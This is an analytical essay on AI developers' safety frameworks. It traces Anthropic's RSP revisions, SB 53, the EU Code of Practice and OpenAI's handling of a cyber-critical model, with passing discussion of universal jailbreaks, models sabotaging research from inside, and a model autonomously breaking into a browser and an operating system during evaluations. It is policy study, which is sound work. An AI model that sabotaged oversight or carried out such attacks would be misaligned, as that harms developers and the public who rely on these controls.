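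A rule for deciding doubtful cases would help a judge a great deal, and might make a numerical threshold unnecessary. Version 2.0 provided one by counting an inconclusive case against the model. An outside reviewer could apply that rule without knowing the exact level of danger, by asking whether the company's argument had an important gap. Two reviewers might still disagree, but the doubt would count against the company.

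Version 3.4 gives outside reviewers a more limited role. They consider whether a report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They may dispute the company's view that the benefits justify the risks, but nobody asks them whether the model should be released. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for the industry if third parties determined which safety arguments are adequate.

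Exact rules and strong judges can also conflict. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate low delegation, because a detailed rule leaves the judge less to decide. During the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for exact definitions of each crime in order to limit the court's authority. A developer could limit its auditors in the same way by giving them a detailed checklist. But Abbott and colleagues observe that parties are often more willing to accept a judge if they believe rules will constrain the judge too. A company may therefore agree to outside review only if it can set the questions, and the benefit of the review then depends on which questions it chooses.

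### When breaking a promise breaks the law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover certain topics, including how the company defines and assesses capability thresholds, but the company decides where to set those thresholds and how precisely to word them. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the law raises obligation and gives California's attorney general and courts a role in applying the text, but leaves its precision to the developer.

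An exact promise then becomes a liability. Anthropic's four lapses under version 1.0 show how, although they happened before the law existed. A prosecutor could prove from a calendar that the company had finished its tests three days late, but would need experts and internal records to prove that its testers had not used the best elicitation techniques known to the company. A company's lawyers would therefore probably advise it to remove the deadline, although the poor elicitation was the more serious lapse.

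The small size of the penalty limits this pressure. Fines depend on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Bad publicity and attention from other regulators could cost them more. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

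Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance but keep the underlying standards flexible. If lying were the only offence, a company could miss an exact deadline, admit it and pay no fine. Its lawyers would have much less reason to object to deadlines, and precise wording would still help a prosecutor expose a lie. But the company could also break its promises openly without penalty. SB 53 penalises both breaking commitments and lying about compliance, and Anthropic endorsed it, noting that developers would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face fines.

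SB 53 also requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is stricter than Anthropic's RSP, which requires only a record of the differences. The justification doesn't have to convince anyone, so a company can still loosen a clause before the clause applies, but it has to give a reason that critics can examine. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model.

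The European Union asks for more substance in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and explain in a changelog how and why they have updated their frameworks. A signatory that made its thresholds vague to avoid liability could therefore violate the code by doing so.

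The code still leaves companies considerable freedom in how they analyse and reduce risks. When Anthropic announced its intention to sign, it praised the code as an example of flexible safety standards. METR (2025) has published an example framework that draws mainly on the code and contains wording that any developer may copy. Shared wording would make frameworks easier to compare. It would also make exact language weaker evidence of a company's intentions, since the company might have copied it from a template.

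### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is meant to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements. According to Anthropic, the framework sets out a tiered system for evaluating models and explains how the company reduces risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The RSP remains the company's voluntary account of what good practice should be, even where it goes beyond or differs from the law.

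The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP. Someone who read only the RSP could conclude that the company no longer had a policy on these dangers.

SB 53 and two versions of Anthropic's RSP define catastrophe differently. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the scale it meant. SB 53 sets much lower figures, covering certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic gives no figures. It refers to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", says it is using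 the plain meaning of the term, and leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents.

Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework has an advantage for people who want ambitious policies. If SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow only the compliance framework, breaching the RSP alone would presumably not lead to a fine for breaking the framework. The company could then write exact and demanding goals into the RSP with little legal risk. But those goals would also lack the law's protection, and Anthropic could presumably loosen them without the public justification that SB 53 requires. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company falsely claimed to be following the RSP. Developers with a single framework face a harder choice, because a prosecutor can use any ambitious sentence they add as evidence against them.

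The known rewrites do not show that liability has led companies to write more vaguely, though it plausibly could. In August 2025 xAI loosened its promise to notify law enforcement, and in September Google DeepMind dropped its figure for faster AI research, both shortly before California's governor signed SB 53. The companies may have been anticipating that law or responding to the EU code, which appeared in July, but they may also have had commercial reasons or changed their minds about the risks.

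Version 3.0 of the RSP came out in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic attributed its looser commitments to competitors and the difficulty of measuring risk, and it had already moved its legal obligations into a separate document. Later revisions made one part of the RSP, the threshold for automated AI research, more detailed. A model now reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also reaches it if AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

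These details are also weak evidence about the effect of liability, since they appear in the voluntary document. Stronger evidence would be a safeguard that a company describes precisely in its voluntary policy but vaguely in its legal one, or a deadline that a company removed from its framework on a lawyer's advice.

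## Whether the rewrites were forced by error or by rising cost

Defenders of flexible wording think companies rewrite exact promises because those promises prove wrong, while critics suspect they do it when keeping the promises becomes a burden. Anthropic revised its RSP seven times between version 2.0 and July 2026 and gave a reason for most of the changes, so readers can compare its record with both explanations.

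The explanations overlap, because a company can misjudge how much of a burden a promise will be. One way to separate them is to ask whether Anthropic would have made the same change if keeping the old clause had been no burden. A company would want to replace a test that measures the wrong thing even if the test were easy to run, but it would have no reason to drop a working safeguard unless the safeguard was expensive or could not be ready in time.

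### The seven revisions

The table lists the main changes. The reasons come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the dated notes on the company's website. A change counts as looser if it requires less of the company or makes a threshold harder to reach.

| Version | Change | Stated reason | Direction | How near the old clause was to applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
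| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tighter | No old clause |
| 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and requires security against states for the upper level | The same | Tighter | Concerned future models |
| 2.1 | Drops the promise to define the next level in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Looser | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
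| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the pause commitment with promises that depend on competitors | A company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe | Looser | Less than nine months before Anthropic declared an AI research threshold met |
| 3.0 | Adds the Roadmap and regular Risk Reports | To give staff public goals and readers a fuller account of risk | Tighter | No old clause |
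| 3.0 | Drops cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons | To focus on the risks it prioritises most | Looser, though the compliance framework covers them | The weapons clause was in force |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Specifies that the AI research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Looser than one of the two readings | Seven months before the same declaration |
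| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may also pause in cases the policy does not cover | Readers found the wording unclear | Neutral | It was already free to do so |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None | Tighter | No old clause |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely | Unclear | Unclear |
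| 3.4, July 2026 | Rules out steady or slowing progress as a way to reach the AI research threshold | The threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration | Looser | Anthropic's own figures were close to the threshold a week later |
| 3.4 | Guarantees the full Risk Report to 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Some of the content is too sensitive for a growing company | Looser | In force |
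| 3.4 | Lets a Risk Report describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Very recent changes are hard to include on short notice | Looser | In force |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | None, but it already did so | Tighter | No old clause |

Version 3.4 was still the current text in mid-November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, Zinner (2026) cited it as the policy in force and found nothing on the policy's web page later than the August Risk Report.

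Changes that tightened the commitments mostly added reports, reviewers or thresholds for later models. Nearly all those that loosened them concerned clauses that were in force or would have mattered within nine months. Rising cost would produce this pattern, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was the cause. Staff often discover a rule's faults when they prepare to apply it, so a company that was only correcting mistakes would also make many of its changes late. The stated reasons therefore have to count for more than the timing.

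### The promise to define the next level

When critics asked in May 2025 about the 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to version 2.0, but the promise does not appear in that version's changelog entry. Anthropic first recorded its decision "not to maintain" the commitment in the entry for version 2.1, five months after version 2.0 and seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

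Anthropic's stated reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be able to do a junior researcher's job but be of little use to a state weapons programme, and the two abilities call for different safeguards. In that case "the next level" has no clear meaning, so a promise to define it needs rewording even if keeping the promise would be no burden. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

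Anthropic also did part of what it had originally promised. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, contained two thresholds that called for ASL-4 safeguards: substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Readers could see which abilities would require the next level but learned little about the safeguards, because Anthropic described ASL-4 security only as protection against theft by states and promised more information in a future update.

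Version 2.2 required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, which is a whole level later than the 2023 promise required. Under that promise, the company would have had to write the ASL-4 standard while it was still working towards ASL-3, before anyone knew which product the standard would delay. The later wording let it wait until it knew what it could build, and then write a standard it could meet.

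Anthropic never published the promised update. In version 3.0 it stopped defining future levels, and it now explains that a specific list of controls for them had proved "overly rigid". But version 2.0 had already replaced such lists with general standards, so the rigidity of lists doesn't explain why Anthropic published no general standard for ASL-4. The difficulty its staff had with the ASL-4 goals, which Karnofsky described, explains this better. The argument about levels accounts for the new wording of the promise, but the safeguards seem more likely to be missing because the work was hard and would have created a burdensome obligation.

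### Insiders and ASL-3 security

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and made one substantive change, in a footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 Security Standard had covered theft by Anthropic's own employees and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. On 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the ASL-3 standards into effect.

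Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than by the rare skill the word suggests. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access. An ordinary engineer who can make such a request therefore counts. Among insiders, the standard still covered only those with neither kind of access, as a "basic" insider risk.

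Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected soon after the launch that the excluded group might include a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant. He also argued that the company had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. "Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and gave reasons, although on its website it called the revision minor.

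Those reasons differ for the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without its protections. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any question, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the danger. For AI research, it worried about models sabotaging the company's work from inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

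The weapons argument leaves out the possibility that an employee who steals the weights could publish them, giving everyone the unprotected model. The company can repair its defences after a jailbreak, but it cannot recall a published file. Theft may still be much less likely than a jailbreak, as Anthropic thought, but its consequences would last longer.

The argument about AI research would also count against the ASL-3 security requirement, which version 2.2 kept. If the danger rarely depends on theft, it is unclear why a model past that threshold needs ASL-3 security at all. Neither argument relies on anything Anthropic had learned recently. Anthropic had revised the policy six weeks earlier and left the footnote unchanged.

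If Anthropic could have protected against these employees immediately and without effort, it would have had no reason to exclude them, because extra protection against theft does no harm. Karnofsky, who worked at the company at the time, later wrote that such protection was unrealistic in the time available. His account and the official reason can both be true. The official reason explains why Anthropic thought dropping the requirement was acceptable, but the company dropped it that week because the launch was approaching.

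Greenblatt's complaint would have been weaker if Anthropic had kept the old text, launched the model and reported that the company did not yet meet the standard for insiders. The policy's rule on interim measures covered such a case. Anthropic would have had to argue that its interim measures were equally good, and staff could have compared that argument with the unchanged standard.

### The pause commitment

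Version 2.2 still opened by describing the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. Nine months later, in version 3.0, it replaced the commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others choose. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

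Taken at face value, this is a claim of error, because a pause that makes the world less safe defeats its own purpose. But Anthropic knew about its competitors before 2026. It had discussed them in the first version of the policy, and the 2024 escape clause covered a rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company could have kept the pause as its normal rule and used the clause if that situation arose, but it removed the rule before then.

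Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In the first case it could lose some of its lead and stay ahead, and in the second it would be catching up on safety with rivals that had accepted similar burdens. It withdrew the promise for the cases in which a pause would set it back most. This suggests that rising cost led to the rewrite, although by Anthropic's argument a pause in those cases would also harm the public.

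It is harder to say how close the company was to having to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's job, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case about the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals, so it would not have forced a pause by itself. Anthropic had already decided to publish reports of this kind for its strongest models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

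AI R&D-5, the upper threshold, was the harder one to comply with. Version 2.2 required at least security against states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated R&D threshold of version 3.4, which covers much the same capabilities. Had it reached that conclusion under version 2.2, it would probably have had to stop, because Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to achieve such security within two years without a pause or something equally drastic.

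This comparison is limited because the two thresholds differ in wording and the November verdict rested on forecasts. Anthropic might also have judged the evidence differently if the verdict had meant stopping. Even so, the commitment was closer to taking effect in February than a reader of the policy would have guessed. Security against states is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own plan at this threshold consists of ambitious security research, complete logging of its AI development, and other internal measures.

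Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. In the narrow sense it did not, since the policy had always allowed the company to change it. The charge concerns people who relied on the earlier text, for example when deciding to work for the company or defend it, and who could not know how long the text would last. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that eight months later, in October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments to slow or stop among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei, its chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying one of its models and supporting SB 53. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial. These decisions are evidence that the company cares about safety, but they do not bear on whether its written promises last.

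Williams and Freund were more favourable, since they prefer honesty about constraints to an empty promise. Their defence assumes that Anthropic would not have kept the commitment, so it is a version of the cost explanation that credits the company with admitting the problem early. Williams and Freund also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding adequate replacements. They think that whether the update does good overall depends on how those developers react and how Anthropic carries it out.

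Later that year Anthropic did delay a model. According to HuffPost Greece's news report *Anthropic*, Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. He said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to better protect its weights and improve its standards for alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) before training began, and it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also moved dozens of employees from developing models to security and monitoring.

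Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that it was willing, and it counts against the idea that the company dropped its commitment because it would never slow down. But the delay was a much smaller sacrifice than the old commitment might have required. Anthropic also chose the length itself, and nobody outside the company could have complained if it had chosen not to delay.

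### The automated R&D threshold

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. If AI tools let researchers write twice as much code, but there were too few chips to run all the resulting experiments and models improved only 1.3 times as fast, the threshold would be met on the second reading but not on the first.

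In April, with version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first reading. On its website, it called this a minor clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its original intent.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress compared with what it would be without AI, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's illustration starts with computing power and efficiency each growing threefold a year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. But if chips became scarce and progress without AI fell to threefold a year, AI tools that brought it back up to ninefold would also double the rate, because two years of threefold gains make 3 × 3 = 9.

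Under version 3.4 this does not count. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the example, progress would have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI. It says steady progress gives no particular reason to expect this. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

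The reasoning is coherent but leaves out a danger. In the example, AI supplies half of all progress on the logarithmic scale, and humans may already find that half hard to supervise. If chips became plentiful again, progress would also jump without any change in the models. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it has not done so.

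The timing may look suspicious, because version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and the August Risk Report assessed the models of 15 July. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in the report that early indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

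The July exclusion is very unlikely to have produced this result, because it concerns steady or slowing progress, and progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, in its broader investigation, estimated the recent pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is precise, at exactly two times, but it lies well inside that range, so the measurements were too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached it.

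Anthropic then declared the threshold met while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner traced the change through the company's prospectus, which it amended twice in just over two weeks. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

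A company that had reworded a threshold to escape it would be unlikely to declare four months later, based on forecasts, that the threshold had been met. This supports Anthropic's claim that it was trying to get the definition right. The law on misleading investors may also have encouraged the disclosure. Zinner could not find a separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

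The episode also fits Karnofsky's prediction that companies will assess risk more candidly when the assessment no longer forces them to stop. Critics can read it less charitably, since Anthropic made the admission only after removing the most burdensome consequence. The sequence of events fits both readings equally well.

Outsiders can do little to check the declaration. Anthropic made METR leave out its forecasts for future models, among other things. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its RSP.

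It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. The policy's rules on outside review and on delaying for safety apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In the system card for its newest model, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The company's rate of progress can therefore meet the threshold even if no particular model has. Anthropic rewrote this clause twice in four months to make it clearer, but the link between the trigger and its consequences is still open to interpretation.

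### What a revision tells an observer

An observer who cannot see a company's motives can still estimate how much a revision should lower their trust in it. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose half of all companies are sincere, meaning they intend to keep their promises even when it is inconvenient, and half are not. The second and third columns show how often each kind of company does what the observer sees.

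| What the observer sees | Sincere firms | Insincere firms | Probability that the firm is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| A revision of any kind | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| A clause loosened just before it would apply | 5% | 35% | 88% |

Of 100 sincere and 100 insincere firms, 40 sincere and 70 insincere ones revise their policies, so a firm that revises has a 64% chance (70 ÷ 110) of being insincere. Only 5 sincere firms loosen a clause just before it would apply, compared with 35 insincere ones, so a firm that does this has an 88% chance (35 ÷ 40) of being insincere. A revision alone is weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere firms also learn and correct mistakes. The direction and timing of the revision are much more informative.

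The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that sincere firms rarely loosen a clause at the last minute. If they often find faults only when they start to apply a rule, the share of sincere firms that do so might be 20% rather than 5%. The probability of insincerity then falls to 35 ÷ 55, or 64% again. An observer should therefore ask whether the company has identified a fault in the clause that it could not easily have found earlier.

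An observer should also avoid counting related revisions as separate evidence. In the example, a late loosening multiplies the odds of insincerity by seven, so two unrelated ones would multiply them by 49, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. But if a company drops two requirements because it underestimated how hard security would be, both revisions follow from a single mistake. A sincere company can also give in to costs it did not foresee, so evidence that cost drove a revision is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

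Anthropic's changes to the automated R&D threshold fit the error explanation best. The April revision removed an ambiguity that outsiders had pointed out. The July revision came at a delicate moment and made the threshold harder to reach, but it corrected an identifiable problem and did not stop the company from declaring the threshold met. The two thresholds added in March 2025 also look like improvements, since they created obligations for future models and removed none. The new threshold for novel weapons may also fit this explanation, but Anthropic explained it too briefly for outsiders to tell.

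The exclusion of insiders fits the explanation that Anthropic rewrote its commitments because they had become more burdensome to keep. Anthropic named no new fact, the old protection would have done no harm, and the change came eight days before the company needed it. Anthropic openly made some of the smaller revisions of July 2026 for the same reason. It expected the 30-day allowance for Risk Reports to make its standard of thoroughness "easier to meet", and it restricted the full reports to fewer employees because leaks had become more of a concern as the company grew.

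Both explanations fit Anthropic's decisions to drop its promise to define ASL-4 and to remove the pause commitment. The numbered levels were a poor way to group unrelated dangers, but Anthropic could still have described the safeguards it would need next. It made the pause commitment without knowing how its competitors would behave, and it misjudged whether it could secure its models against states. These were errors about how much the company would have to give up to keep the promise. Anthropic had said in May 2025 that the safeguards were achievable, and it gave up the commitment when it no longer believed it could put them in place without falling behind.

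## Whether more specific texts go with different conduct

If exact wording constrains developers, they should act differently where their texts are exact. A company's reasons for rewriting a promise don't show how it behaved while the promise was in force. The best evidence comes from the few occasions when a model reached, or might have reached, a threshold and the company had to do something expensive. One of the earliest was at Anthropic in May 2025, seven months after it had loosened its wording.

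### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy required it to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, although the company described the step as precautionary and proactive. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed those safeguards, and its announcement explained that the policy requires stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. That rule was written for this situation and was one of the more definite parts of the policy's October 2024 text.

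Anthropic's safeguards against misuse were narrow. They were meant to stop the model from guiding someone through the long process of making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not to withhold single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic used its Constitutional Classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. If they found one, staff planned to generate similar attacks and train a new filter on them.

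More than 100 controls protected the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access, and staff computers could run only approved software. The limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems were still preliminary, and the company didn't expect them to be tight enough to catch a thief in time until later. As the previous section described, it had narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders eight days before the launch.

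The policy left the choice of these measures largely to the company, but Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to jailbreaks without "something very much like the RSP". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them cheap to run and update them. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same filters. These people reported to different managers and disagreed about what was dangerous. The RSP gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions that might affect it.

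This is the judgement of an insider, since Karnofsky advised on the policy and reported to the officer who ran it. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. The company makes a claim similar to his in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of version 3.0. Still, his account explains how the policy had its effect.

If Karnofsky is right, a framework can change what a company does without setting exact figures, since the standard for jailbreaks was a general one. He thinks such a policy works because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a goal it has publicly linked to safety, even if the commitment is not ironclad. The goal has to be clear enough for staff to know when they have fallen short, which takes less precision than an outsider would need to prove a breach.

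Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with only ASL-2 safeguards, according to its system card for the two models. The policy therefore seems to have determined which model got the more expensive protections. But a careful company without a written policy might also have reserved them for its more capable model, which weakens this evidence.

OpenAI took similar steps at almost the same time under a different text. In June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's models were approaching its framework's High threshold for biology, and it described how it was strengthening its safeguards and security. Both companies may have been following their frameworks, but they may also have been responding to the same advance in model capabilities, or to each other.

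### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept and removed

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised two clear levels tied to "specific operational commitments". A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm considerably worse, and a model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

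The changelog in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists several removals. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because staff had not used them, so it gave up little there. Removing persuasion mattered more, since OpenAI had until then treated it as a category of catastrophic risk. The company reasoned that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules could deal with it. In Fortune (2025), Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the framework as a whole "another example of the technology sector's hubris" and objected that the decision on persuasion "ignores context".

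OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with autonomous replication, into a new group of "research categories", which have no capability thresholds. Anthropic had reduced its own replication threshold to a checkpoint six months earlier. That two companies dropped the same trigger makes it look more like the original idea was a mistake than that they were making an excuse. But the two decisions may not be independent, because the companies read each other's policies. OpenAI lists other developers' updated frameworks among the influences on its revision, and notes that its adoption of Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's revised RSP.

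One of the most exact clauses in the 2025 text concerns AI research. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of progress, although it uses a different baseline. OpenAI could go much further before its clause applied, even though the two clauses would rate about equally on a count of their figures.

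Google DeepMind's framework has fewer exact clauses to compare with the company's conduct. The 2024 version let the company choose its safeguards and decide whether to pause. In 2025, the company also removed the number from its threshold for faster AI research. If it kept training a model past one of the framework's thresholds, outsiders could not tell from that decision alone whether it had broken a promise. The lack of a known breach is therefore little evidence of good conduct.

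### Astra at the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply the highest level of its framework in August 2026, to a model called Astra, which it released the following month as GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the framework's wording with what the company did.

| Part | Wording of April 2025 | Conduct in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. | On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the threshold. |
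| Test | Automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and deeper investigation by experts. A committee weighs all the evidence. | New benchmarks, expert-supervised attacks on real software, and tests by an outside company. |
| Safeguard | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as after release. | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of all its work with tools. |
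| Consequence | "Halt further development" until the company has specified standards for this level. | OpenAI paused the work that missed its new controls and continued other work. |
| Procedure | The company expects to update the framework before any model reaches this level. | OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August. |

The trigger contains no figures, and OpenAI could have argued about its meaning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Experts told the model to attack a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and the model needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

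Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to avoid its commitment could have cited those failures, or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI interpreted the loose wording against its own commercial interest, and announced its first finding the day after reaching it.

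OpenAI admitted that a model had crossed a threshold even though the consequence in its text was a halt to development, which is about as burdensome as possible. This fits poorly with the theory that burdensome consequences discourage companies from making such admissions, which Williams and Freund report as one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0. OpenAI's staff may simply have been honest, or they may not have expected the halt to be much of a burden, and the wording gave them some reason not to.

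The clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the standard, get outside approval for it, or fully implement it. The clause also appears in a column headed "guidelines". OpenAI's 7 August announcement of its finding also listed stricter controls it was introducing. If that list was a Critical standard, the halt had ended before the public heard of the problem; otherwise, OpenAI seems to have broken the clause by continuing to train and test Astra afterwards.

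OpenAI did not discuss the clause in that announcement, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, or in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Someone with access to the company's records could find out when it settled on its new controls, but would still have to decide whether they qualified as a "Critical standard", which the framework doesn't define. The clause is therefore exact about requiring a halt but imprecise about what ends it. OpenAI could have fixed this in 2025 without knowing anything about Astra, for example by requiring the board to approve and publish the standard before work resumed.

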